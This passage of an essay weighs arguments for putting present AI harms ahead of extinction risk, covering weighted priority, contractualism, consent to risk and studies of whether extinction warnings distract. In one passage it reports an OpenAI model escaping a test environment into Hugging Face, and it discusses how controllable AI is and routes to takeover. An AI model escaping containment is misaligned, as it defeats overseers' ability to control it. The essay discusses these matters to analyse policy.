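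1,000w > 2,460(sw + 1 − s)

Everyone A saves gets the weight w. Among the people B saves, a share s gets it and the rest count once.

| Share of humanity as badly off as A's beneficiaries (s) | Weight that A needs in order to win (w) |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.5 |
| 10% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 3.9 |
| 30% | 6.6 |
| 40% | 92 |
| 41% or more | No weight is enough |

The required weight rises so steeply because a very large weight makes everyone else's deaths almost irrelevant, and the choice then depends on how many of the worst off each programme saves. If s is 50%, B saves 1,230 of them in expectation and A saves 1,000, so giving them more weight only increases B's lead.

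The result therefore depends on whom A helps. According to UNDRR, more than 4 billion people, about half of humanity, have no social protection. Someone whose benefits an algorithm has wrongly stopped is in the same position in that respect. If lacking social protection is the standard for being among the worst off, s is about 49% and no weight is large enough to put A first. If A instead helped exploited workers who were among the poorest tenth of the world, a weight of three would be enough.

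The probability of extinction still matters. Without any weight, A is better if the probability is below about 1.2%. Even an unlimited weight raises that limit only to about 12% if s is 10%, and to about 4% if s is 30%. If a catastrophe kills only some people, the relevant share is the share of the victims who are badly off. If the poor made up half the dead, as they easily might, a weight on their lives would again favour B over A in this example.

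A defender could give the extra weight to people who have been wronged instead of to people who are badly off. A company or public body has wronged A's clients, but nobody has wronged a person who dies in an asteroid strike. This works well as an argument against spending on asteroids. But if AI killed everyone because companies had been reckless, those companies would have wronged every victim. The extra weight would then apply to both programmes and favour neither.

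### A gamble the worst off might accept

Extra concern for the worst off could even be a reason to accept more risk from AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are already alive. On average they have about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that building it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

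(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If the new medicine raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be about 33%.

Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from the gamble of building superintelligence than people with long, comfortable lives ahead of them, and that many of them cannot wait for safer odds. Giving these groups extra weight would therefore favour building it sooner. One exception is the view that a life is complete at about 70. On that view the young are worse off, because they may never reach 70, and giving them extra weight favours waiting. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because people over 80 often place a high value on living longer.

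Bostrom's argument counts against B if B works by slowing AI down. It doesn't make A a better programme, because the benefits he describes come from future medicine and not from redress for present harms. The argument also depends on the poor receiving the new treatments, which someone who worries about how companies treat marginalised people has good reason to doubt.

### Putting injustice first without exception

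Giving the worst off lexical priority would not favor A if s were above 41%, because B would save more of them. To avoid this comparison, a defender would need a rule that puts present injustices, rather than badly-off people, ahead of everything else. Under that rule, society could spend nothing on preventing a catastrophe while a single grave injustice remained.

Such a rule would also apply outside AI. It would forbid a health ministry to stockpile vaccines, or diplomats to work on preventing nuclear war, as long as one innocent person was in prison. There will probably always be at least one, so the lower priority would never get any money. Few people who want present AI harms to come first also want governments to stop preparing for pandemics.

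Uncertainty makes the rule even harder to apply. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories of this type risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. A grant for legal aid, for example, can only offer a chance of freeing an innocent prisoner. If the rule applies to any chance at all, the funder must prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of freeing one more prisoner to a certain way of stopping a pandemic. If the rule applies only to certainties, it never applies, because no grant is certain to work.

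The obvious compromise is to apply the priority only above a threshold, say a 50% chance of success. But if two grants each have an independent 40% chance of freeing someone, neither has priority on its own, while the pair does, because together they have a 64% chance of freeing at least one person. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical theories can still give satisfactory guidance about risky choices. That would make the rule coherent, but it could still forbid stockpiling vaccines.

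A defender can make the priority more believable by limiting it to harms that a person or organization is causing. For example, a police force must stop using a program it knows to be unreliable, whatever else it wants to achieve. This is plausible even as an absolute rule, partly because stopping often takes little money away from preventing catastrophes.

Compensation for past harm is different, because an emergency can sometimes take precedence over it. In an example from Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, Bill has broken Ann's window out of malice and can either repair it or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death. He should save Carl first. But a wrongful arrest is much worse than a broken window, so its victim has a stronger claim than Ann to immediate compensation.

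Another way to limit the rule is to guarantee everyone a minimum. A government could promise anyone harmed by an automated decision a lawyer, a quick human review and repayment of lost income, and decide all further spending by weighing costs and benefits. Many countries already guarantee poor defendants a lawyer while also preparing for epidemics.

Giving priority to a guaranteed minimum seems the most attractive form of lexical priority for a government, provided that the minimum is affordable. But it doesn't clearly exclude extinction risk, because it is hard to justify a list of minimum guarantees that includes a quick appeal against a benefits decision but leaves out reasonable protection from violent death.

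### Risk without consent

Justice may also be a reason to stop companies from building dangerous AI. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that AI companies, unlike the driver, have hardly asked anyone. Stuart Russell told AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026).

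If the driver makes the jump without asking and the car lands safely, many people would say he has still wronged his passengers. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to build an ethics of risk on this idea, including a right not to have others expose us to risks of relevant harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a legal version of the argument on the right to life in international human rights law. That law also covers many present harms. For example, automated credit scores can affect a person's access to housing and work, and benefit algorithms can interfere with social rights.

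An advocate who says police may not gamble with innocent people's freedom will therefore find it hard to say that a company may gamble with their lives. On this view, neither may go ahead, and the right alone does not show which problem a regulator should deal with first.

The right also can't forbid every risk. Driving to the shops slightly endangers pedestrians, and a ban on all such dangers would rule out almost everything people do. According to a summary from Stockholm University, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought rights theorists would need a threshold to avoid this. The right would then forbid only risks above the threshold, so whether building an AI system violated the right would depend on the probability of disaster.

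Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has said he would accept at most a 2% risk of extinction from AI. Häggström warns against applying a limit like this to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, so the limit would have to cover the whole series.

Consent raises a similar difficulty. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop any large engineering project. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent and, in *Full speed ahead!*, suggests at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, but surgeons normally have to get the patient's consent.

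The right against risk mainly binds the people who create the danger. A charity that pays for legal aid instead of AI safety research exposes nobody to that danger, so this argument doesn't oblige it to choose B. But the argument does mean that a government can't appeal to justice for the victims of biased software and then judge extinction risk by cost-benefit analysis alone.

### Judging a risk before and after

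Contractualists compare people's claims one at a time, but they disagree about when to measure them. On the ex ante approach, the strength of a person's claim depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a one-in-1,000 risk of death gives someone a claim one-thousandth as strong as certain death would. On the ex post approach, contractualists look at the possible outcomes and consider what complaints the people harmed in them would have.

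Frick (2015) defends the ex ante approach in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018) explains the approach in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with one of Frick's cases, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens to the children |
|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, but each has one permanently paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
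| 3 | 999,000 survive unharmed, and 1,000 whom doctors can already name will certainly die |

About 1,000 children would die with either vaccine 2 or vaccine 3, but Frick ranks vaccine 2 first, vaccine 1 second and vaccine 3 last. To see why, suppose Ann is the only patient. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0, vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99 and vaccine 1 gives her 8. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. Doctors who chose vaccine 2 could tell each child, including those who later died, that they had done what was best for that child, but doctors who chose vaccine 3 could not say this to the 1,000 named children who would die.

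On the ex post approach, doctors should choose vaccine 1. With vaccine 2, some child will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg. Hare (2016) sides with Frick on this kind of case in *Should we wish well to all?*, arguing that people should do what is best in expectation for everybody.

The ex ante approach may weaken the case for putting present harms first. Face-matching software might protect every resident from crime but send a few innocent people to jail. If everyone faces the same small risk of arrest and gains enough safety to outweigh it, the software resembles vaccine 2, and nobody has a strong enough ex ante complaint to rule it out. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that this approach can't explain why the victims of such practices are owed reasonable compensation. But if the software makes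 more mistakes with Black faces, Black residents face a higher risk than others and may have a strong complaint even before any arrest.

Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation is also ex ante reasoning. If building superintelligence improved everyone's prospects, a company could try to justify it to each person the way doctors could justify vaccine 2. But Bostrom accepts that the best time to build it differs between a healthy young person and a dying old one, so no launch date would be best for everyone.

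If Curran is right about Arthur and his ten patients, both approaches favour the funder choosing a near-certain rescue over a tiny cut in a shared risk. Rethink Priorities reaches a similar result ex ante, but concedes that work on AI would come first if extinction were probable enough and the work made enough difference. It also favours malaria nets, so contractualism may not lead a charity to choose programme A. Fried (2015) is more sceptical of the whole project. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* argues that many contractualist principles about risk are ways of adding up harms under another name, and that the others would forbid nearly all ordinary conduct if people applied them widely.

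### Known and unknown victims

Many people feel a stronger duty to a victim they can identify. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* contrasts Jessica, a child trapped in a well, with the children who will fall into wells next year unless someone caps the wells. Jessica is an identified victim, and the others are statistical victims. Legal aid helps identified victims, and audits mostly help statistical ones.

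Rüger uses a hostage case to argue that identity shouldn't matter. A villain has put 26 people in separate glass boxes, 25 of which have extra-thick walls. He will either shoot at the thin box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the 25 thick ones, leaving the people inside disfigured but alive and lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists agree that you should save Zeta if you can see that she is in the thin box.

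Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If the villain shoots at the thin box, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of dying and an expected well-being of about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.52. Everyone's ex ante prospects are therefore better if he kills the person in the thin box. Rüger cannot see why painting over the glass should mean that Zeta dies, and concludes that contractualists should adopt a modified ex post approach.

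*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes another way out, discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know. Zeta would then keep her full complaint even when the glass is opaque, because she was always going to be the one to die. This approach is harder to apply to extinction. If the way a system is built already determines whether it will kill everyone, people may have either a full complaint or none, and nobody can tell which.

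Ignoring identity also causes problems. In an example from Curran, a fatal disease will kill exactly one of a million people, and a pill that causes nausea would prevent it. Each person would rather run the tiny risk than take the pill, so doctors who focus on the person who would die have to make a million people sick against their own interests. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism fits many intuitions about such cases but perhaps cannot fit all of them. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* concludes that reasonable people can differ, which leaves governments with the problem of making policy for citizens who disagree.

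Whichever side is right, the distinction does little to distinguish present harms from extinction. If only identified victims had priority, the priority would cover legal aid but not audits. If identity doesn't matter, next year's wrongful arrests count as much as this year's, and so do deaths in a future catastrophe. Extinction is also unusual in that we can identify its victims in advance. The only doubt is whether it will happen, and if it does, the victims will include Jessica, Zeta's real-life counterparts and everyone else alive at the time.

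### The versions that survive

The weighted version holds only within limits. A funder can use it to choose A if few people are as badly off as A's beneficiaries and B's lead is fairly small. A lexical rule covering all social spending fails, but a duty to stop one's own wrongful conduct holds whatever the probability of extinction. A guarantee of an affordable minimum of redress also holds, although a government that offers one probably also owes its citizens some protection from catastrophe.

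The principle that grave and nearly certain claims come first also holds for a charity choosing between legal aid and a small grant for AI safety. Anyone who relies on it must accept that it could also favour helping one patient over protecting a city from a volcano. The right not to face a serious risk without consent still holds if it has a threshold, but dangerous AI development and wrongful arrests both violate it, so it cannot give priority to preventing either.

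## What goes wrong when the three reasons are run together?

Many people who put present AI harms first give more than one reason. They can reasonably do so, but they have to support each one, and the reasons should not contradict each other. Writers often switch from one reason to another without saying so, and their opponents often reply to a reason the writer never gave.

Many examples come from the autumn of 2026. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger backed him, putting the risk at more than 10%, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Critics replied within days.

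### How the critics argued

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues mostly from probability. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) writes that he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligent machine with bad motives would manage to kill every last person. He calls even the best attempt he knows, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, weak on this point. But he thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. His headline concerns 2030, and he doubts that machines will try to take over "anytime soon", so his argument is less reassuring about the 2040s.

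Marcus also thinks campaigners against extinction do little good. He says none of the safety work they have sponsored has produced a working solution to the core problem, and that their warnings have made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. In the funder's choice, the first claim suggests that f, the share of extinction risk that programme B removes, is close to zero, and the second suggests that f could be negative. Each claim needs its own evidence and reply.

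Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin, accepts that people should worry about a future superintelligence but calls the debate about it "besides the point", because AI is already doing immense harm. His main reason is that this harm is certain. Yet his most striking example is the chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship, which he says could have started a war that went nuclear and threatened human survival. Nobody knows how likely that was, so a rule that gave no weight to risks of unknown probability would exclude his own example.

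The science writer Philip Ball relied more on the limits of what people can know. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) complains that Hubinger's 10% "seems plucked out of thin air". He also discusses an incident in which an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and into the data platform Hugging Face. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and could have switched the model off at any time. Her point bears on the probability of extinction because it is about how controllable AI is. It is consistent with Ball's complaint about the 10%, since he can show that one piece of evidence is weak without estimating the probability himself.

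Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in an interview that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," but he fears that the subject is crowding out discussion of jobs, schools and health care (Mills 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). In The Intercept, Natasha Lennard makes a similar complaint about tech executives and explicitly sets aside the question of what they believe.

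| Writer | Main reason for attending to present harms | Claim about the effect of extinction warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Probabilistic: nobody has described a convincing route to extinction | They have made AI companies richer |
| Jacobin (Marcetic) | Partly epistemic: present harms are certain | They make people forget those harms |
| Ball | Epistemic: the 10% has no visible basis | They may hide real dangers |
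| Lennard | Partly epistemic: present harms are "already known" | They help executives avoid the subject |
| Mills (Mollick) | Partly epistemic: the other problems are "already going to happen" | They leave no room for other policy |

Marcetic and Lennard come closest to arguing from justice, since both dwell on who suffers and who profits. But listing victims only establishes that people have been harmed, and showing that their claims should come before anyone else's also requires a principle of justice.

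In the table, "partly epistemic" means that the writer stresses the certainty of present harms, which is the second premise of the epistemic argument. The third premise, that a risk of unknown probability deserves no weight, is much harder to defend. Mollick rejects it, because he thinks people should worry about the apocalypse too.

### Calling the risk both low and unknowable

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which Melanie Mitchell told El País that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". If "speculative" means that nobody has good evidence either way, then nobody has good evidence that extinction is very unlikely. But Mitchell gives a reason for thinking it unlikely: she expects a superintelligent system to care about human values. Her two claims are consistent if by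 "speculative" she means only that her opponents have little evidence for their side.

Narayanan and Kapoor are a harder test because they reject every estimate of the probability. Yet in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they say that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call "techno-optimist". A thousandth of 15% is 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. They also call the typical view among people who work on AI safety "rather alarmist". These remarks can make it look as though they have a low estimate after all.

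The most natural charitable reading is that Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about what the word "optimistic" means. A passenger who thinks there is a 15% chance that the plane will crash is not an optimist about flying, and we can say so without knowing how often planes crash. In the same way, they can say how low an estimate would have to be to count as optimistic without believing any estimate is correct. "Alarmist" can also describe alarm that goes beyond the evidence, so someone who shouts "fire" on a guess is being alarmist even if there turns out to be a fire.

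This removes most of the conflict. A second charitable reading would make the two grounds work together. Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who does put stock in the forecasts should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because research has found that people trained in forecasting do better than specialists. That suggests an argument they don't set out themselves:

1. Either forecasts of extinction are good enough to guide policy, or they are not.
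2. If they are, governments should use the superforecasters' figures, which are low enough to put present harms first.
3. If they are not, governments should give the risk no weight.

Therefore present harms come first either way.

People who argue like this don't contradict themselves, because they don't claim that the risk is both low and unknowable. But Narayanan and Kapoor could not easily accept premise 2. They say that even a 1% risk would justify drastic policies, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% implies more than a third as many expected deaths as a 1% risk would. Their conclusion therefore depends on the epistemic ground alone.

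The two claims are also compatible if "low" means only that the probability is below some limit, such as 0.015%. Someone who says this would need evidence for the limit.

They would also have to check that the limit is low enough. If the risk were exactly 0.015% and programme B removed a thousandth of it, B would prevent 1,230 deaths in expectation, slightly more than programme A's 1,000. If B removed a hundred-thousandth, it would prevent about 12.

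### Changing the reason under challenge

Three weeks after objecting to Hubinger's number, Ball wrote in the Prospect magazine article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists defer to it. On the BBC's Newsnight, the presenter said only "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

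The article's title makes a claim about the risk, which a complaint about framing can't support. Even if journalists have been far too deferential to the industry, the industry may still be right about the danger. Editors often write headlines, so this mismatch may not be Ball's fault. His move from numbers to framing is also more a change of emphasis than a retreat, since both of his complaints are about treating an insider's opinion as evidence.

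For a worse case, suppose a critic tells a parliamentary committee that the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible. A member points out that the median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 10% chance of one by 2100 if progress is rapid. The critic replies that such numbers are meaningless. When the member asks how she then knows that the risk is negligible, she says that the victims of biased software should come first anyway. She could defend each answer, but she has abandoned two claims without admitting it. If she repeats the first claim to the next committee, this exchange will have achieved nothing.

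A fallback argument is honest when the listener knows from the start which claims the speaker accepts and which he grants only for the sake of argument. Marcus, for example, says he doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, or that they are superintelligent yet, and adds that even someone who believed both would still have to explain how everybody ends up dead. Lawyers often argue this way, saying that their client wasn't there and that, if he was, he acted in self-defence.

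One way to find out which reason matters to someone is to ask whether they would still put present harms first if that reason turned out to be wrong. Marcus might change his mind about the risk if somebody described a convincing route to extinction, though he would presumably still object that the campaigners' warnings help AI companies. Someone who holds the strictest version of the justice reason would still put present harms first, whatever the forecast.

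### Replying to the wrong reason

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The philosopher Huw Price thought the editors had forgotten a basic rule of safety, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price named his article *Big bang, low bar* (2024) after this rule.

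Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, found that the engineers he surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests that the risk limit for a technology that could kill eight billion people should be no higher than the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, which he puts at about one in 10 million.

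This is a good reply to someone who wants to ignore extinction because it is improbable. The editors had partly invited it by contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks". But they also complained that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation, and that a small group of executives and technologists dominates the discussion while others are left out. Citing an accident rate can't answer the last complaint, which is about who has a say. We can also use Price's rule to decide when a risk is too big to ignore, but not to decide which of two risks should come first. He recommends working on both.

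Price's rule seems to need only a small probability. But he considers the objection that it would forbid almost anything if someone claimed the stakes were high enough. He replies that this isn't a problem for AI, because the probabilities people have claimed are "very far from tiny". That is consistent with the rule, but it makes his case depend on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. He defends using such estimates on the grounds that decision-makers often have to work with experts' rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. A critic who objects that the probability is unknown would have to explain why relying on rough judgements is acceptable for space shuttles but not for AI.

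A high forecast is an especially poor reply to Meredith Whittaker. In the interview reposted by Belshaw, she complained about waiting until the most privileged are in danger too. Someone who replies that there is a 10% chance of extinction is telling her how likely the privileged are to be harmed too, which is close to what she was complaining about. A more relevant reply is that extinction would kill the low-wage workers and disabled people she wants to protect.

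The forecast would matter if Whittaker meant only that harm to marginalised people should count for more, because a high enough probability of extinction can outweigh any finite extra weight given to that harm. So an opponent has to ask what kind of priority she means before offering a forecast.

Critics of extinction warnings can make the same mistake in reverse. Ball responds to the warnings partly by asking about fraud, copyright and deepfakes. These are serious problems, but they don't make extinction any less likely. Senator Bernie Sanders, who takes the warnings seriously, also misses the objection he faces. He told Newsnight that when the experts themselves are giving these warnings, you would have to be a "moron" not to listen. People who object that the probability is unknown already know that some experts are worried. They doubt that the experts can reliably estimate it, and to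 answer them Sanders would need to describe a reliable method.

### Why distraction is not a fourth reason

A fire alarm distracts everyone from a meeting. Whether that is a bad thing depends on whether there is a fire. In the same way, someone who shows that extinction warnings take attention away from present harms has not yet shown that the attention should go back. The full argument needs another premise:

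1. Attention to extinction risk takes attention or money away from present harms. (About cause and effect.)
2. Present harms deserve that attention or money more. (About priority.)

Therefore people should give less attention to extinction risk.

The probabilistic, epistemic and justice arguments are meant to establish premise 2, so anyone who makes the distraction claim still needs one of them.

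The funder with one budget is the clearest example. Every dollar that goes to programme B is diverted from programme A. Nobody disputes this, but the funder still doesn't know which programme to choose.

Mollick's complaint that extinction is taking "all the attention" suggests how he could defend the second premise. The thousandth article about the apocalypse probably does less good than the tenth about how companies should use AI at work. This argument concerns where a little more attention would do the most good, so it relies on the same expected-value reasoning as the probabilistic ground. It could be right even if extinction were the more important problem overall.

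Lennard is also suspicious of technology executives' motives, because she finds it convenient for them to talk about extinction just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms is growing. If they are doing this to escape regulation, that would be dishonest, and wrong whichever problem matters more. But people sometimes give true warnings for bad reasons. Alcohol would still be dangerous if a tobacco company paid for a campaign against it to draw attention away from cigarettes.

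### Whether extinction warnings do distract

The distraction claim still matters in practice. If it is false, governments can deal with extinction risk while taking little away from the people AI is harming now, and they will have to choose between the two less often.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the claim from newspaper and magazine articles. On their version, talk about extinction has four effects:

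- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.

A second premise is that if talk about extinction has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with real harms. The conclusion is that it does distract them. Even if every step were correct, it would not follow that anyone should change their priorities.

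Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect happens, whether extinction warnings cause it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction warnings, because it could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. They also note that executives in the tobacco and energy industries gained influence over policy by playing risks down.

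Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They find limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline. As for politicians, Governor Newsom signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks.

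They do accept that some distraction is possible. For example, cleaning bias and abuse out of training data helps with present harms but may do little to prevent extinction, so a regulator who cared mainly about extinction might neglect it.

This evidence is fairly weak, because it consists mostly of individual cases and general trends. Newsom's record shows that a politician can act on present harms while people around him are talking about extinction, but not how many laws he would have signed without that talk. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of March 2023. His affiliation is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to reject it.

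Marcus's claim that investors "toss in billions more" whenever someone predicts doom has similar problems. Lennard reports that AI shares fell during the September warnings, the opposite of what Marcus's claim suggests. But share prices and venture capital can move in different directions, and a few days of trading prove very little.

The draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws comes closer to real distraction than any of these cases, because people could lose existing protections in a bargain over future dangers. But senators could regulate catastrophic risks without overriding state laws.

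### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third used only Americans, and the second was half American and half British.

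Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Not every experiment included all three ratings.

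The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing them, by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes some chance findings likely, and after they corrected for this the result was just short of statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found no such effect. People in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause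 immediate harms than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about present harms. They can't show how extinction warnings affect a newspaper's front page, a legislature's timetable or a foundation's budget. The questionnaire asked all participants about present harms, which reminded them of a subject that extinction headlines might have pushed out of their minds. In ordinary life, someone who has read five articles about extinction may not come across one about benefit algorithms.

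*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the dangers of treating AI as if it were human, treats the result in this limited way, as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Hoes was also careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

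The three experiments measured only what people think straight after reading some headlines. The LessWrong forum post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* goes well beyond this evidence with its claim that Hoes checked whether extinction risk distracts from immediate harms and "the claim simply is not true".

Even a perfect study of whether concern about extinction risk distracts from present AI harms would not settle the three main arguments. If it found no distraction, extinction could still be very improbable, its probability could still be impossible to estimate, and people harmed by AI could still have the stronger claim to the next dollar. If it found a great deal of distraction, the shift in attention would be good if extinction risk was the more urgent problem and had been neglected.

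### Treating every critic as a sceptic

People who worry about extinction often assume that anyone who wants to talk about present harms thinks the danger is imaginary. Price groups critics who want to concentrate on AI's immediate risks with people who are "dismissive" of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues call criticism of the attention given to extinction "AI risk skepticism", a term they take from two other writers.

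Some critics are sceptical about extinction risk. Democracy Now! reports that Timnit Gebru thinks claims about extinction are overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. But Mollick and Marcetic both say people should worry about the danger. Calling them sceptics leads their opponents to offer proof of a danger that Mollick and Marcetic already accept.

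The label also groups people who want very different things. Swoboda and colleagues mention Gebru alongside Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, who said that current problems with AI deserved our full attention. Gebru wants courts to hold AI companies liable for the harm they do, and Clegg worked for one of the largest. The same forecast would probably not persuade either of them.

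Besides the distraction argument, Swoboda and colleagues examine two other popular arguments. One is that AI could destroy humanity only through ordinary human failings such as carelessness and malice, which society already has good reason to reduce, so there is little need for separate work on a machine takeover. The other is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous system, beginning with the decision not to build it. Both concern how likely extinction is or how much special efforts to prevent it would add. The paper doesn't claim to cover every objection, but none of the three arguments it examines is the one from justice. A reader who knew the critics only from this paper could easily conclude that the whole dispute was about the size of the risk.

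### What podcast guests disagree about

If most of the dispute were about facts and forecasts, the justice ground might not matter much in practice. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, September 2026) seems to support that view. Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists mostly of long interviews, many with people who work on AI.

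Two AI models separately broke down what each guest said about AI's risks into conclusions and their supporting premises, and a third model compared the results and produced a final version. The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about extinction with every pessimistic one by a different guest and looked for where the two conflicted. Koçak and colleagues call a disagreement a "root" if it would not disappear once the speakers settled another one.

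For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree about a forecast, namely whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. They also disagree about cause and effect, in this case whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable, so the models' analysis of this pair showed no conflict of values.

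Across all the pairs that disagreed about extinction, 40.1% of root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts and 19.0% about current facts. Only 11.1% were about values, and the remaining 4% or so were about definitions. If this were typical of the whole debate, research could in principle settle most of it.

The obvious worry is that people often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues have two answers:

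- The models also looked for premises that a speaker had implied without stating, and 42.5% of the value premises they found were of this kind.
- The sceptics and worried experts who argued for eight weeks in 2023 had plenty of time to bring hidden values into the open, and their disagreement also turned out to be mostly about causes and forecasts.

The method can also find disagreements about values when they are more common. They made up about a third of all disagreements when guests talked about AI companions and human relationships.

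These are reasonable answers to the worry that the models missed something the guests believed, but they don't address who the guests were. Koçak and colleagues chose the podcast because it is prominent, the conversations last two or three hours, and the same host asks everyone about technology and values. They describe the guests who discuss AI as ranging from safety researchers to leading technologists and entrepreneurs. That description doesn't suggest many civil-rights lawyers, data workers or people who have lost their benefits because of an algorithm. The 2023 exercise can't fill the gap, because its organisers also chose people for their views on how dangerous AI is.

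So the podcast probably under-represents the justice ground, but changing the guest list would not be enough to correct this. Suppose two guests both think there is a 10% chance of extinction. One would give the next dollar to legal aid because victims have the stronger claim, and the other would give it to safety research. They disagree only about values, and this is the disagreement that matters for priorities. But the study would miss it, because it would class both guests as pessimists about extinction and it compares pessimists only with optimists.

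The study's section on jobs suggests what such comparisons might find. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree partly about whether a change that makes people better off on average still calls for urgent action if it harms some of them, which is close to the justice reason. Such disagreements were unusual among these guests, since differences in values made up only 6.7% of the root disagreements about jobs.

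The 11.1% therefore concerns why podcast guests disagree about how dangerous AI is. To learn how often people disagree about what should come first, researchers would have to compare people who accept the same probability of extinction but would spend the money differently.

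## What does each reason tell a funder or legislator to do?

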